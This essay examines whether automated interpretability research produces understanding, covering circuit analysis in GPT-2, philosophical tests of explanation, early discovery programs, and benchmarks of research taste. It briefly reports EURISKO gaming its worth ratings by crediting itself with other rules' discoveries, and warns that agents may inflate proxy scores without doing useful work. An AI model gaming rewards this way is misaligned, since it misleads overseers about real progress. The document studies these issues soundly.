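# Automating Interpretability Research: Understanding or Only Pattern Finding?

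## What interpretability researchers do, and what would count as understanding

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside the network. A neural network consists of many simple computing units connected in layers, and training sets a number for the strength of each connection. Engineers design the training process but do not decide what the network learns from it. They can read every number in the trained network and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another.

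Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace modern work of this kind to about 2014, when researchers visualized what the units of an image classifier responded to and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in later ones. Soon afterwards, others examined the units of text models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Manual inspection was slow, and models have since grown far too large for this, so researchers automate it. Software extracts candidate units by the million, and language models write a description of each. The newest systems are research agents, language models that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe one that designs its own experiments on the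 parts of a model and revises its hypotheses in light of the results.

Systems that automate interpretability research might produce understanding, or only a very large collection of patterns. Computer scientists have faced a similar question since the 1960s, when they began writing programs that find concepts, structures and laws in data. Answering it for interpretability requires knowing what the researchers do and what would count as understanding.

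### Parts and tools

A neuron is a single computing unit, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given input. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher turns that activation up or down, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things. Most neurons don't fit this ideal, and a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans.

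Researchers therefore also work with features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, in one neuron or spread over many. Refusal is an example. In some models, it corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. When researchers add this direction to the activations, the model becomes more likely to decline a request, and when they subtract it, less likely. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns. A layer of 1,000 neurons might represent 10,000 features this way, as long as few of them are active at once.

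A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to separate the overlapping features. It learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary and z is a list of numbers that are nearly all zero. One dictionary entry might be active almost only on Python code that reads and writes files. Researchers still dispute whether such entries are better units of analysis than neurons.

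Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. The best-known small circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, one attention head first adds to each position information about the token before it. A second head, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier B, and the model predicts C.

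To find out whether a component matters, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change or remove an internal activation and see how the output changes. Ablation removes the activation. For example, when researchers ablate the induction heads of a small model, the model gets worse at learning from its context. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same component produced on a different prompt. These experiments give stronger evidence that a component matters than reading information from its activations does. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations, can identify a word's part of speech with high accuracy even if nothing later in the network uses that information.

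Interpretability research follows a fairly regular order. A researcher chooses a question, usually about some behaviour of a model, and then the units in which to describe the model. The researcher labels what each component does, forms hypotheses about how the components work together, tests them by intervening, and checks the resulting explanation in ways that could show it to be wrong. If things go well, researchers then combine many such findings into a theory and use the results, for instance to detect or correct unsafe behaviour. Few projects go straight through these steps. According to Haklay and colleagues, analysing circuits by hand has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time, as they go back and forth between prompts, hypotheses and experiments.

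### One circuit, by hand

The indirect-object circuit is the standard example, and research agents can now re-derive much of it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, picks the next word after text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

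Much of the result depended on choices that people made before any experiment ran. The team chose this task because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple algorithm solves it. The second reason gave them a good chance of finding a readable answer. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They chose to measure performance by the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names (3.56 on average). They chose attention heads as their units and left the MLPs alone.

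They also had to decide what it means to remove a head. Setting its output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on its average output. So they replaced the output with its average over other sentences, which had three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. That average keeps the grammar but discards the information about which name occurs twice. An average over the original sentences would have kept too much of the helpful information.

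The team searched backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence, but along one route, from a given head to some later component, they substituted activations from the three-name sentence. If the logit difference dropped, the route mattered. Three heads near the end directly raised the score of the right name, and they attended mostly to that name. When the team checked what these heads would write for names in general, the input name was among the top five output candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called them Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lowered the score of whatever name they attended to. It is unclear why a model would contain them, but the team guessed that they hedge the prediction and so reduce the penalty for mistakes.

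The model predicts Mary rather than John because four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) attend to the second John and reduce the Name Movers' attention to both occurrences of John. They do this mainly by passing on the position of the first John and secondarily by passing on the name. They get the position from Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, which respond to the repetition of John. The Induction Heads in turn depend on Previous Token Heads.

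When the team knocked out all three Name Movers together, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers named the eight with the strongest effect Backup Name Mover Heads, which became the seventh class. This brought the total to 26 heads, whose algorithm can be stated in plain English in three steps: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

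Wang and colleagues then tested the explanation against three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is that of the circuit C with everything outside it knocked out. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The circuit is complete if, for every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K performs about as well as the model without K. There are far too many subsets to try, so the team tested only some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps in performance, but a search that built K one head at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is minimal if every head contributes to its performance. Every head did, though some contributed only about 1%.

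The team also built a cruder circuit without the Backup and Negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's, so anyone relying on faithfulness alone would have had no reason to prefer the full circuit, the better explanation.

The team reported that much remained unexplained. They could not explain the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads, or how the Induction Heads, which earlier research had found doing a different job, come to supply positions. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them left the model unable to do the task, so the MLPs contribute something that the three-step algorithm omits. The team also skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time.

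### Four tests

Pattern finding identifies regularities in the observed cases without showing what produces them. It can still be useful, and can even give researchers control over a model's behavior. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a web-browsing agent that tries to use page elements that do not exist. A probe predicted the error before the model had written a word, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But the researchers had only part of an explanation. They could not find a small set of components responsible, and a minor change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the effect. They also note that most of the field's successful explanations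 come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, like the one about Mary and John.

The line between understanding and pattern finding matters in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two groups that published contradictory explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, both of which looked valid. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), requires any explanation in the field to concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain and make predictions that could fail. Those conditions rule out a probe result on its own, but they don't settle which of two admissible explanations is better, or how much either of them explains. Four tests for judging this bring together most of what philosophers of science have asked for.

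**Prediction on new inputs.** Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it gives to the data people fitted it to, from its fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data nobody had when they wrote it. This is like the difference between performance on a training set and on a test set. The three-step algorithm for the indirect-object circuit can be tested on sentences in which both names occur twice, where it deletes both and has no name left to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran this test by inserting "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, so the algorithm predicts much more failure than occurs. It does locate a real weakness, since the logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12.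 Wang and colleagues had already used the same idea to build sentences on which the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

**Prediction of interventions.** The philosopher James Woodward holds that to explain something is to show what it depends on. In Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, an explanation rests on a relation Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ) that continues to hold when someone intervenes to set the X's to other values and Y changes as a result. It then answers what the two philosophers call "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Their homely example is a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

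Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

with U for unknown sources of error. This is no law of nature, and there are plants for which it is false. It explains a little all the same, because it gives roughly the right answer about what another litre of water would have done to this plant. Explanations get deeper as the range of interventions they survive gets wider. Galileo's law of falling bodies breaks down on Mars, or for a drop from a very great height. Newton's theory includes the mass and radius of the planet as variables and goes on working.

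By this standard the indirect-object circuit has some depth. It predicts what happens when researchers remove random sets of its heads, or most whole classes of them, but it fails badly on the sets that the adversarial search found. Nainani and colleagues found a subtler fault. On sentences with a doubled Mary, the isolated circuit did better than the complete model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With a tripled Mary, the figures were 3.17 and 1.23. An explanation of how a model does a task should not do the task better than the model. The circuit did better because the test knocked out everything outside it, which cut every route by which the repeated Mary could reach the duplicate-detecting heads. Those heads therefore received only the second John, which is the name to suppress. The original sentences could not expose this fault because only John occurs twice in them.

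**Few principles covering many facts.** Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed the view that explanation is unification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* relates. On Kitcher's version, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument that it uses again and again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the idea into a quantity that they call co-explanation. For observations x₁ to xₙ and an explanation E it is

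log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

The value is zero if E treats each observation separately, and it grows as E connects them. A catalogue of correct but unconnected feature labels would score poorly no matter how long it was. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that current methods often neglect both unification and simplicity.

The indirect-object circuit explains its own task fairly well, since its three steps cover every sentence that the 15 templates can generate. Its weak point is the Backup heads, which the team added after a prediction had failed. Of the eight, four resemble Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that they can't easily be patched to fit a result that contradicts them. By that standard, it is unclear whether "backup"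 names a mechanism or a patch. The team suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, had produced the redundancy. That would be a principled explanation, but they left it as a hypothesis.

**Transfer to unstudied cases.** An explanation of one task or model transfers if at least part of it also holds for another. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the claim that similar algorithms recur across networks, but less for the stronger claim that internal representations converge too. The indirect-object circuit transfers well to similar prompts. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the discovery procedure on sentences that mention Mary two or three times, all the heads of the original circuit reappeared, with 10 additional connections in one case and 20 in the other. Evidence of transfer between models is more limited. In a preliminary look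 at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

The philosophers disagree about how much this last test should count. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that an explanation's depth depends on whether it covers how the system under study would behave if it were different, not on whether it generalizes to other systems. For a unificationist like Kitcher, explaining something means fitting it into an account that covers many phenomena. A perfect account of GPT-2 small that held for no other model would be deep for Hitchcock and Woodward but hardly an explanation for Kitcher. Both kinds of generality are useful in interpretability. Someone auditing one deployed model needs to know how interventions would affect that model, while someone worried about next year's models needs findings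 that carry over to them. An automated system could do very well on one test and badly on another, so averaging the tests into a single grade would be a mistake.

### Understanding held by whom?

An explanation could pass all four tests even if no person could follow it. Whether that would be enough depends on what one wants understanding for, but the philosopher Henk de Regt describes what would be missing. In *Scientific Understanding Truth or Dare* (2015), he treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the people who use it, and scientists with different skills find different theories intelligible, according to a review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One sign of intelligibility is that scientists can see a theory's characteristic consequences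 without doing the exact calculation. Wang and colleagues did this when their three steps led them to expect that a second Mary would cause trouble.

De Regt goes further and argues that even a false theory can give understanding, as long as people can work with it. Accepting this is risky in interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to several published explanations that seemed plausible but turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing in the model. Intelligibility is therefore worth requiring in addition to the four tests, but it is a poor substitute for any of them.

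The question "Can automation give us understanding?" can then be read in two ways. On one reading, people themselves must come to understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* defends a similar condition for science in general, that someone who can predict what a thing will do lacks scientific understanding of it unless they can also explain it to others. Barez and colleagues propose measuring people's understanding directly. People who have been given an explanation predict the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen, and the accuracy of people who had no explanation is subtracted from theirs. If the difference is zero, the explanation has not helped them predict the model, even if a machine scores well with it.

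On the other reading, machines can hold the understanding as long as people can consult them. A research agent might correctly predict the effects of interventions across millions of features, using an account too large for anyone to keep in mind. Engineers would ask it what would happen if they made a particular change, and act on its answers. This may sometimes be the only option because, as Barez and colleagues note, networks may represent concepts that people have no words for.

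The two readings imply different difficulties. If people must understand, human attention is scarce, and another million correct labels help only when a person or program condenses them. If consultation is enough, justified trust is scarce, because people need grounds for believing answers without following the reasoning, possibly from a machine with the same faults as the one under study. Researchers can check predictions about new inputs, interventions and unstudied models without following that reasoning, by running the experiment and comparing the results. The readings differ on the demand for few principles, since an account can be compact in an agent's own terms and still be opaque to everyone who has to rely on it.

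## Choosing questions and judging which ideas are worth testing

Interpretability research starts when someone chooses a question. Wang and colleagues chose the task with Mary and John partly because a simple algorithm solves it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to get programs to make such choices in mathematics, medicine and biology, and more recently in AI safety research. The programs usually produce plenty of ideas, but picking the few that deserve a researcher's time has been much harder, and experts often disagree about which ones do.

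### AM and its rules for interestingness

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, proposed concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics. It started with about 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, such as lists, equality and union. Each concept had slots for its definition, examples, generalizations and a numerical rating of its worth. About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, filled the slots, created new concepts and rated the results. AM could not prove anything, so it worked entirely from regularities in examples.

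AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and always did the one with the highest priority. Apart from a scaling step, Lenat's formula for priority was

√(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C).

Each R is the strength of one reason for doing the task. A, F and C are the worths of the task's action type, slot and concept. A task therefore moved up AM's list when it had several reasons behind it or concerned a concept that already had a high worth. Lenat chose the weights by hand.

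The rules for interestingness were fairly general. One was to look at extreme cases. Another raised the worth of a concept that AM had reached by several routes. A third was to try loosening a definition that had hardly any examples. AM applied this last rule to equality after tests on random lists showed that two lists are almost never equal. It loosened the definition until it compared only the lengths of the lists, and from there it reached numbers, addition, multiplication and divisors.

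Next, AM applied its rule about extreme cases and looked at numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes, and AM found that those with exactly three are the squares of primes. It then conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture, from the eighteenth century). A human user monitored the runs but, according to Lenat, rarely gave input.

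After that, AM's new concepts became less and less interesting. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed AM's failure on its inability to discover new heuristics. Its original rules suited sets and got it as far as number theory, but there it needed rules about numbers, which it had no way to make.

EURISKO, AM's successor, treated heuristics as concepts too. Each heuristic had slots and a worth, and other heuristics could modify it. The program helped Lenat win a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and again in 1982, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. One of its new heuristics soon reached nearly the maximum worth. Lenat found that it was doing what AI researchers would now call reward hacking, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever any rule produced a valuable conjecture.

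*AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984) compared the claims in Lenat's thesis on AM with the thesis's details. The thesis describes a simple search guided by general heuristics, but Ritchie and Hanna found special-purpose procedures, some of which seemed written to produce one particular discovery. Their examples included the step to natural numbers. They concluded that readers could not tell from the published account what had produced AM's results.

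Lenat and Brown gave their own diagnosis the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM represented each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing those programs. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short mathematical function often gives another meaningful function. For example, deleting one condition from the test for whether two lists are equal gives a test for whether they have the same length. Heuristics took up much larger blocks of Lisp code, and similar changes to them nearly always gave something useless. Lenat therefore had to design a new language for EURISKO that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, so that small changes would be meaningful.

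On this account, some of AM's apparent taste came from Lisp, and a person had to supply a suitable language for each new subject. Nobody settled how much the heuristics contributed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because no follow-up studies examined why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credited Lenat with going back and trying to explain what had gone wrong, since AI researchers usually abandon such projects after a few examples. But Haase also noted that the automated super-mathematicians AM seemed to promise did not appear.

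### Joining two literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, instead looked for ideas in what scientists had already published. Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. If the two groups of authors don't read each other's work, perhaps nobody has considered whether A affects C. Searching for such links is now called literature-based discovery.

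Swanson's best-known case is in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). People with Raynaud's have attacks in which blood vessels in their fingers and toes constrict, usually in the cold. Papers on the condition described unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped together easily. Papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less thick, reduces clumping and relaxes blood vessels. Hardly any paper cited both literatures. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

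The computer only searched bibliographic databases and returned records. Swanson chose the disease, read the papers, noticed the overlap and checked that the effects went in the right direction. In the 1990s he and Neil Smalheiser automated more of this with a program called Arrowsmith, which took two sets of article titles and listed the words they had in common. A person still had to go through the list, because most shared words connect two subjects in some trivial way.

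The chain from A to C is also not a valid inference. Fish oil might have thinned the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might have been an effect of the disease, so someone had to run a trial. In *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which. Among patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease, cold stopped triggering attacks in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Fish oil also delayed the attacks that did occur. It did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

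This was a good but small result for Swanson. Many later developers have tested their systems by checking whether the systems recover the link between fish oil and Raynaud's. This test is weak because the developers know the answer in advance and because it does not count the bad suggestions a system also makes.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Language models can draw on far more literature than Swanson could, and they can write a full hypothesis with a proposed experiment. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. Some agents generate hypotheses from the literature, others criticize and revise them, and a ranking agent runs a tournament that compares them in pairs, often through a simulated debate. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the type of score used to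 rank chess players, and each win raises it.

The tournament ranks ideas, as AM's interestingness rules did, but uses a language model's judgment instead of Lenat's numbers. The same model generates and judges the ideas, so a high rating is weak evidence that a hypothesis is good. Gottweis and colleagues therefore also asked experts, who gave the system's proposals for 11 research goals an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The team also tested some suggestions in the laboratory. For leukaemia, experts picked from the system's list of existing drugs, and several of their picks slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish.

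The most famous test concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of bacterial DNA that build their own protein shells but need a phage's tail to get into a new cell. The group had worked out how nearly identical pieces ended up in many different species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. The pieces pick up tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter different hosts. The researchers gave the co-scientist some background and asked how the pieces had spread to so many species. Two days later it returned five hypotheses and ranked the group's answer first.

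However, New Scientist reported that the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails, and that the co-scientist had that paper among its inputs. At the time, the researchers assumed that the pieces could take tails only from phages in the same cell, which they later found was wrong. The system may simply have lacked this assumption. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, in different bits, and that the system had put it together.

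So the co-scientist did roughly what Swanson did, and also ranked the right hypothesis above four others, which Swanson's computer could not do. That ranking is useful to a laboratory that can test only one idea. But people had already chosen a question they knew to be important and answerable, and picked out the relevant background. One success also cannot show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

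### Ideas before and after execution

Chenglei Si and his colleagues at Stanford measured the quality of machine ideas on a larger scale in natural language processing, the field that studies language models. In their first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers wrote ideas, and 79 reviewers rated these and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. The system retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. For novelty, the model's ideas scored an average of 5.64 out of 10, and the human ideas 4.84. This system also ran short of new ideas, since only about 5% of the 4,000 remained after it removed duplicates.

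A reviewer who reads an idea has to guess whether it would work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, replaced the guess with an experiment. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea, written either by an expert or by a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, and reviewers then rated the finished projects blind. The scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes between the two stages:

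| Measure | Change for model ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The reversal was clearest in the effectiveness scores. Before execution, reviewers gave the model's ideas 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better, but it does show that the model's early lead came from how the ideas looked on paper. Si and colleagues found that changes made by the people carrying out the projects did not explain the drop. Reviewers of finished projects could see results and applied stricter standards of rigour.

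These ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better. But that is a weaker reason to dismiss the finding that the expert reviewers were, on average, wrong about which group of ideas would hold up.

### Can models judge safety proposals?

If models are going to direct research, they must also be able to choose between ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether they can do this in AI safety. A model reads 92 pairs of research proposals and has to say which proposal in each pair an experienced safety researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation's designers never thought of.

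Ten researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals on their own, discussed it in pairs, and revised their scores. To get clear cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and had reported strong confidence about after discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The scores of the researchers in the other discussion pair agreed with these answers 77% of the time, which the team used as its estimate of human accuracy.

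The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others scored between 41% and the mid-50s, about what guessing would give on 92 pairs. They included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were at the frontier on general agent tests. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking means little.

Part of the problem is a bias that sounds fixable. The models saw the researchers' instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but they still gave this a lot of weight when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals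 also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

It's less clear what the right answers in TASTE measure. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not raise the overall figure, which was 49% afterwards, but it did make confidence a better guide to agreement. Researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion agreed with others 68% of the time, while those with weak or medium confidence did no better than chance. The 77% therefore describes only selected cases in which one researcher felt sure. A more common calculation, which uses only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83%, but it covers just 50 of the 92.

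Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about predictions, but not how much novelty is worth compared with tractability.

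Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong raised two more objections. One noted that the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. The benchmark's author conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but he argued that a good reasoning model should be able to get at least as much from its thinking time as from a simulated conversation. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals.

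The proposals may also put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had filtered its own proposals several times before any person saw them, keeping the ones it rated highly. This would have removed most of the weak proposals that a model can easily recognize. The remaining differences were ones that Opus 4.6 had missed or disregarded, and other models might do the same. Testing models on unfiltered proposals would show how much this matters.

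TASTE is a fair test of whether a model could replace the quick feedback a colleague gives on a draft proposal, and most models currently could not. Because nobody carried out the proposals, it is a poor test of whether a model can pick the research that will turn out best. Si and colleagues showed that expert opinion of an untested idea can be far from the eventual result. A model with better foresight than the ten researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them. There is no evidence that any of the tested models has better foresight, but the benchmark could not detect it if one did.

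Other measures also have faults. *TastyBench* (2025) tests whether models can predict how fast papers will gather citations. Models did this badly, but the paper suggests that citations are a flawed proxy for quality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that models, when used as reviewers, focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with experts.

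Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development and had them decide which experiments to run, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn also counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal does not measure it.

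### Which questions should interpretability ask?

Interpretability researchers disagree about this. In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks, working out their internal algorithms as fully as possible. It would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those its members are especially suited to. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal.

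In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to know how a Claude model would behave if it did not suspect that it was being tested. Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better than more complicated methods. Experiences like this led the DeepMind team to recommend, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that researchers begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. The team still allows projects that start from curiosity, but advises setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task to check that the findings are useful.

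The choice affects what counts as success. The correction that Aghzal and colleagues made to their web-browsing agent is an excellent result on a proxy task that counts errors, but it is only a fragment of an explanation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the two kinds of success conflict. Interpretability methods take more work than methods that ignore the network's internals, and if researchers always compare the two, the projects that survive will be the ones that beat the benchmark, whether or not anyone learned how the network works.

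A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and argued that it is nearly impossible to predict what the most important breakthroughs will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of mechanics and evolution, especially before they had the theories. This is a reasonable argument for letting some people follow their curiosity. It is less useful to a team deciding what to do next year, because we remember Newton and Darwin for their success and have forgotten most of the equally curious people whose questions led nowhere.

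The pragmatic approach suits automation because a proxy task comes with a score, and research agents are good at raising scores. In August 2026, agents at Anthropic trying to reduce ten measurable alignment failures found methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But somebody has to pick the proxy, and if it is badly chosen, agents can raise the score without doing useful research, much as EURISKO's heuristic got credit by putting its name on other rules' discoveries.

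DeepMind based its decision partly on experiments, in which simple methods had often done as well as elaborate ones. The team also had to predict which problems will matter most when much more capable AI arrives, and judge how much a partial fix now is worth compared with a deeper explanation later. Forecasts and value judgments like these were the two most common reasons that the researchers in TASTE gave for disagreeing about a proposal.

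## Choosing the units in which a network is described

Wang and colleagues chose attention heads as their units and did not analyze the MLPs, so their three-step algorithm could not include anything the MLPs contributed. Automated systems have the same limit, because a program that searches for explanations can only combine the units it is given, and a longer search won't make up for bad ones. Critics of the early discovery programs made this point about one called BACON. Interpretability researchers have been arguing about their own units for years, and in October 2026 one of the people who had persuaded the field to give up on neurons announced that he had been wrong.

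### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley began the BACON program at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. Their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987) describes how BACON looks for laws in tables of numbers. The program's best-known result is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to complete one orbit.

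The simplest version of BACON needs only three rules for this:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, report a law.
- If two quantities rise together, form their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, form their product.

The table below gives distances as multiples of the Earth's and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
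| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two to get D³/P². This quantity is constant, so BACON reports it as a law. The law is Kepler's third, which BACON found in three steps without using any astronomy.

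Langley and colleagues filled the first two columns with the quantities they already knew from astronomy to matter, though they could have included each planet's brightness, colour or number of moons. Choosing distance from the Sun already assumes Copernicus's Sun-centred model, because observations did not fix the planets' relative distances in the older Earth-centred astronomy. A planet's distance also changes along its orbit, so somebody had already averaged it.

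The numbers are also very clean. When the team ran BACON on seventeenth-century measurements of Jupiter's moons, D³/P² ranged from about 51 to 58, and BACON treated it as constant only because the program allowed for that much error. Finally, the three rules are useful only if a law exists and consists of products and ratios. Kepler could not be sure of either, and as a young man he had tried to derive the planets' distances from a nest of regular solids.

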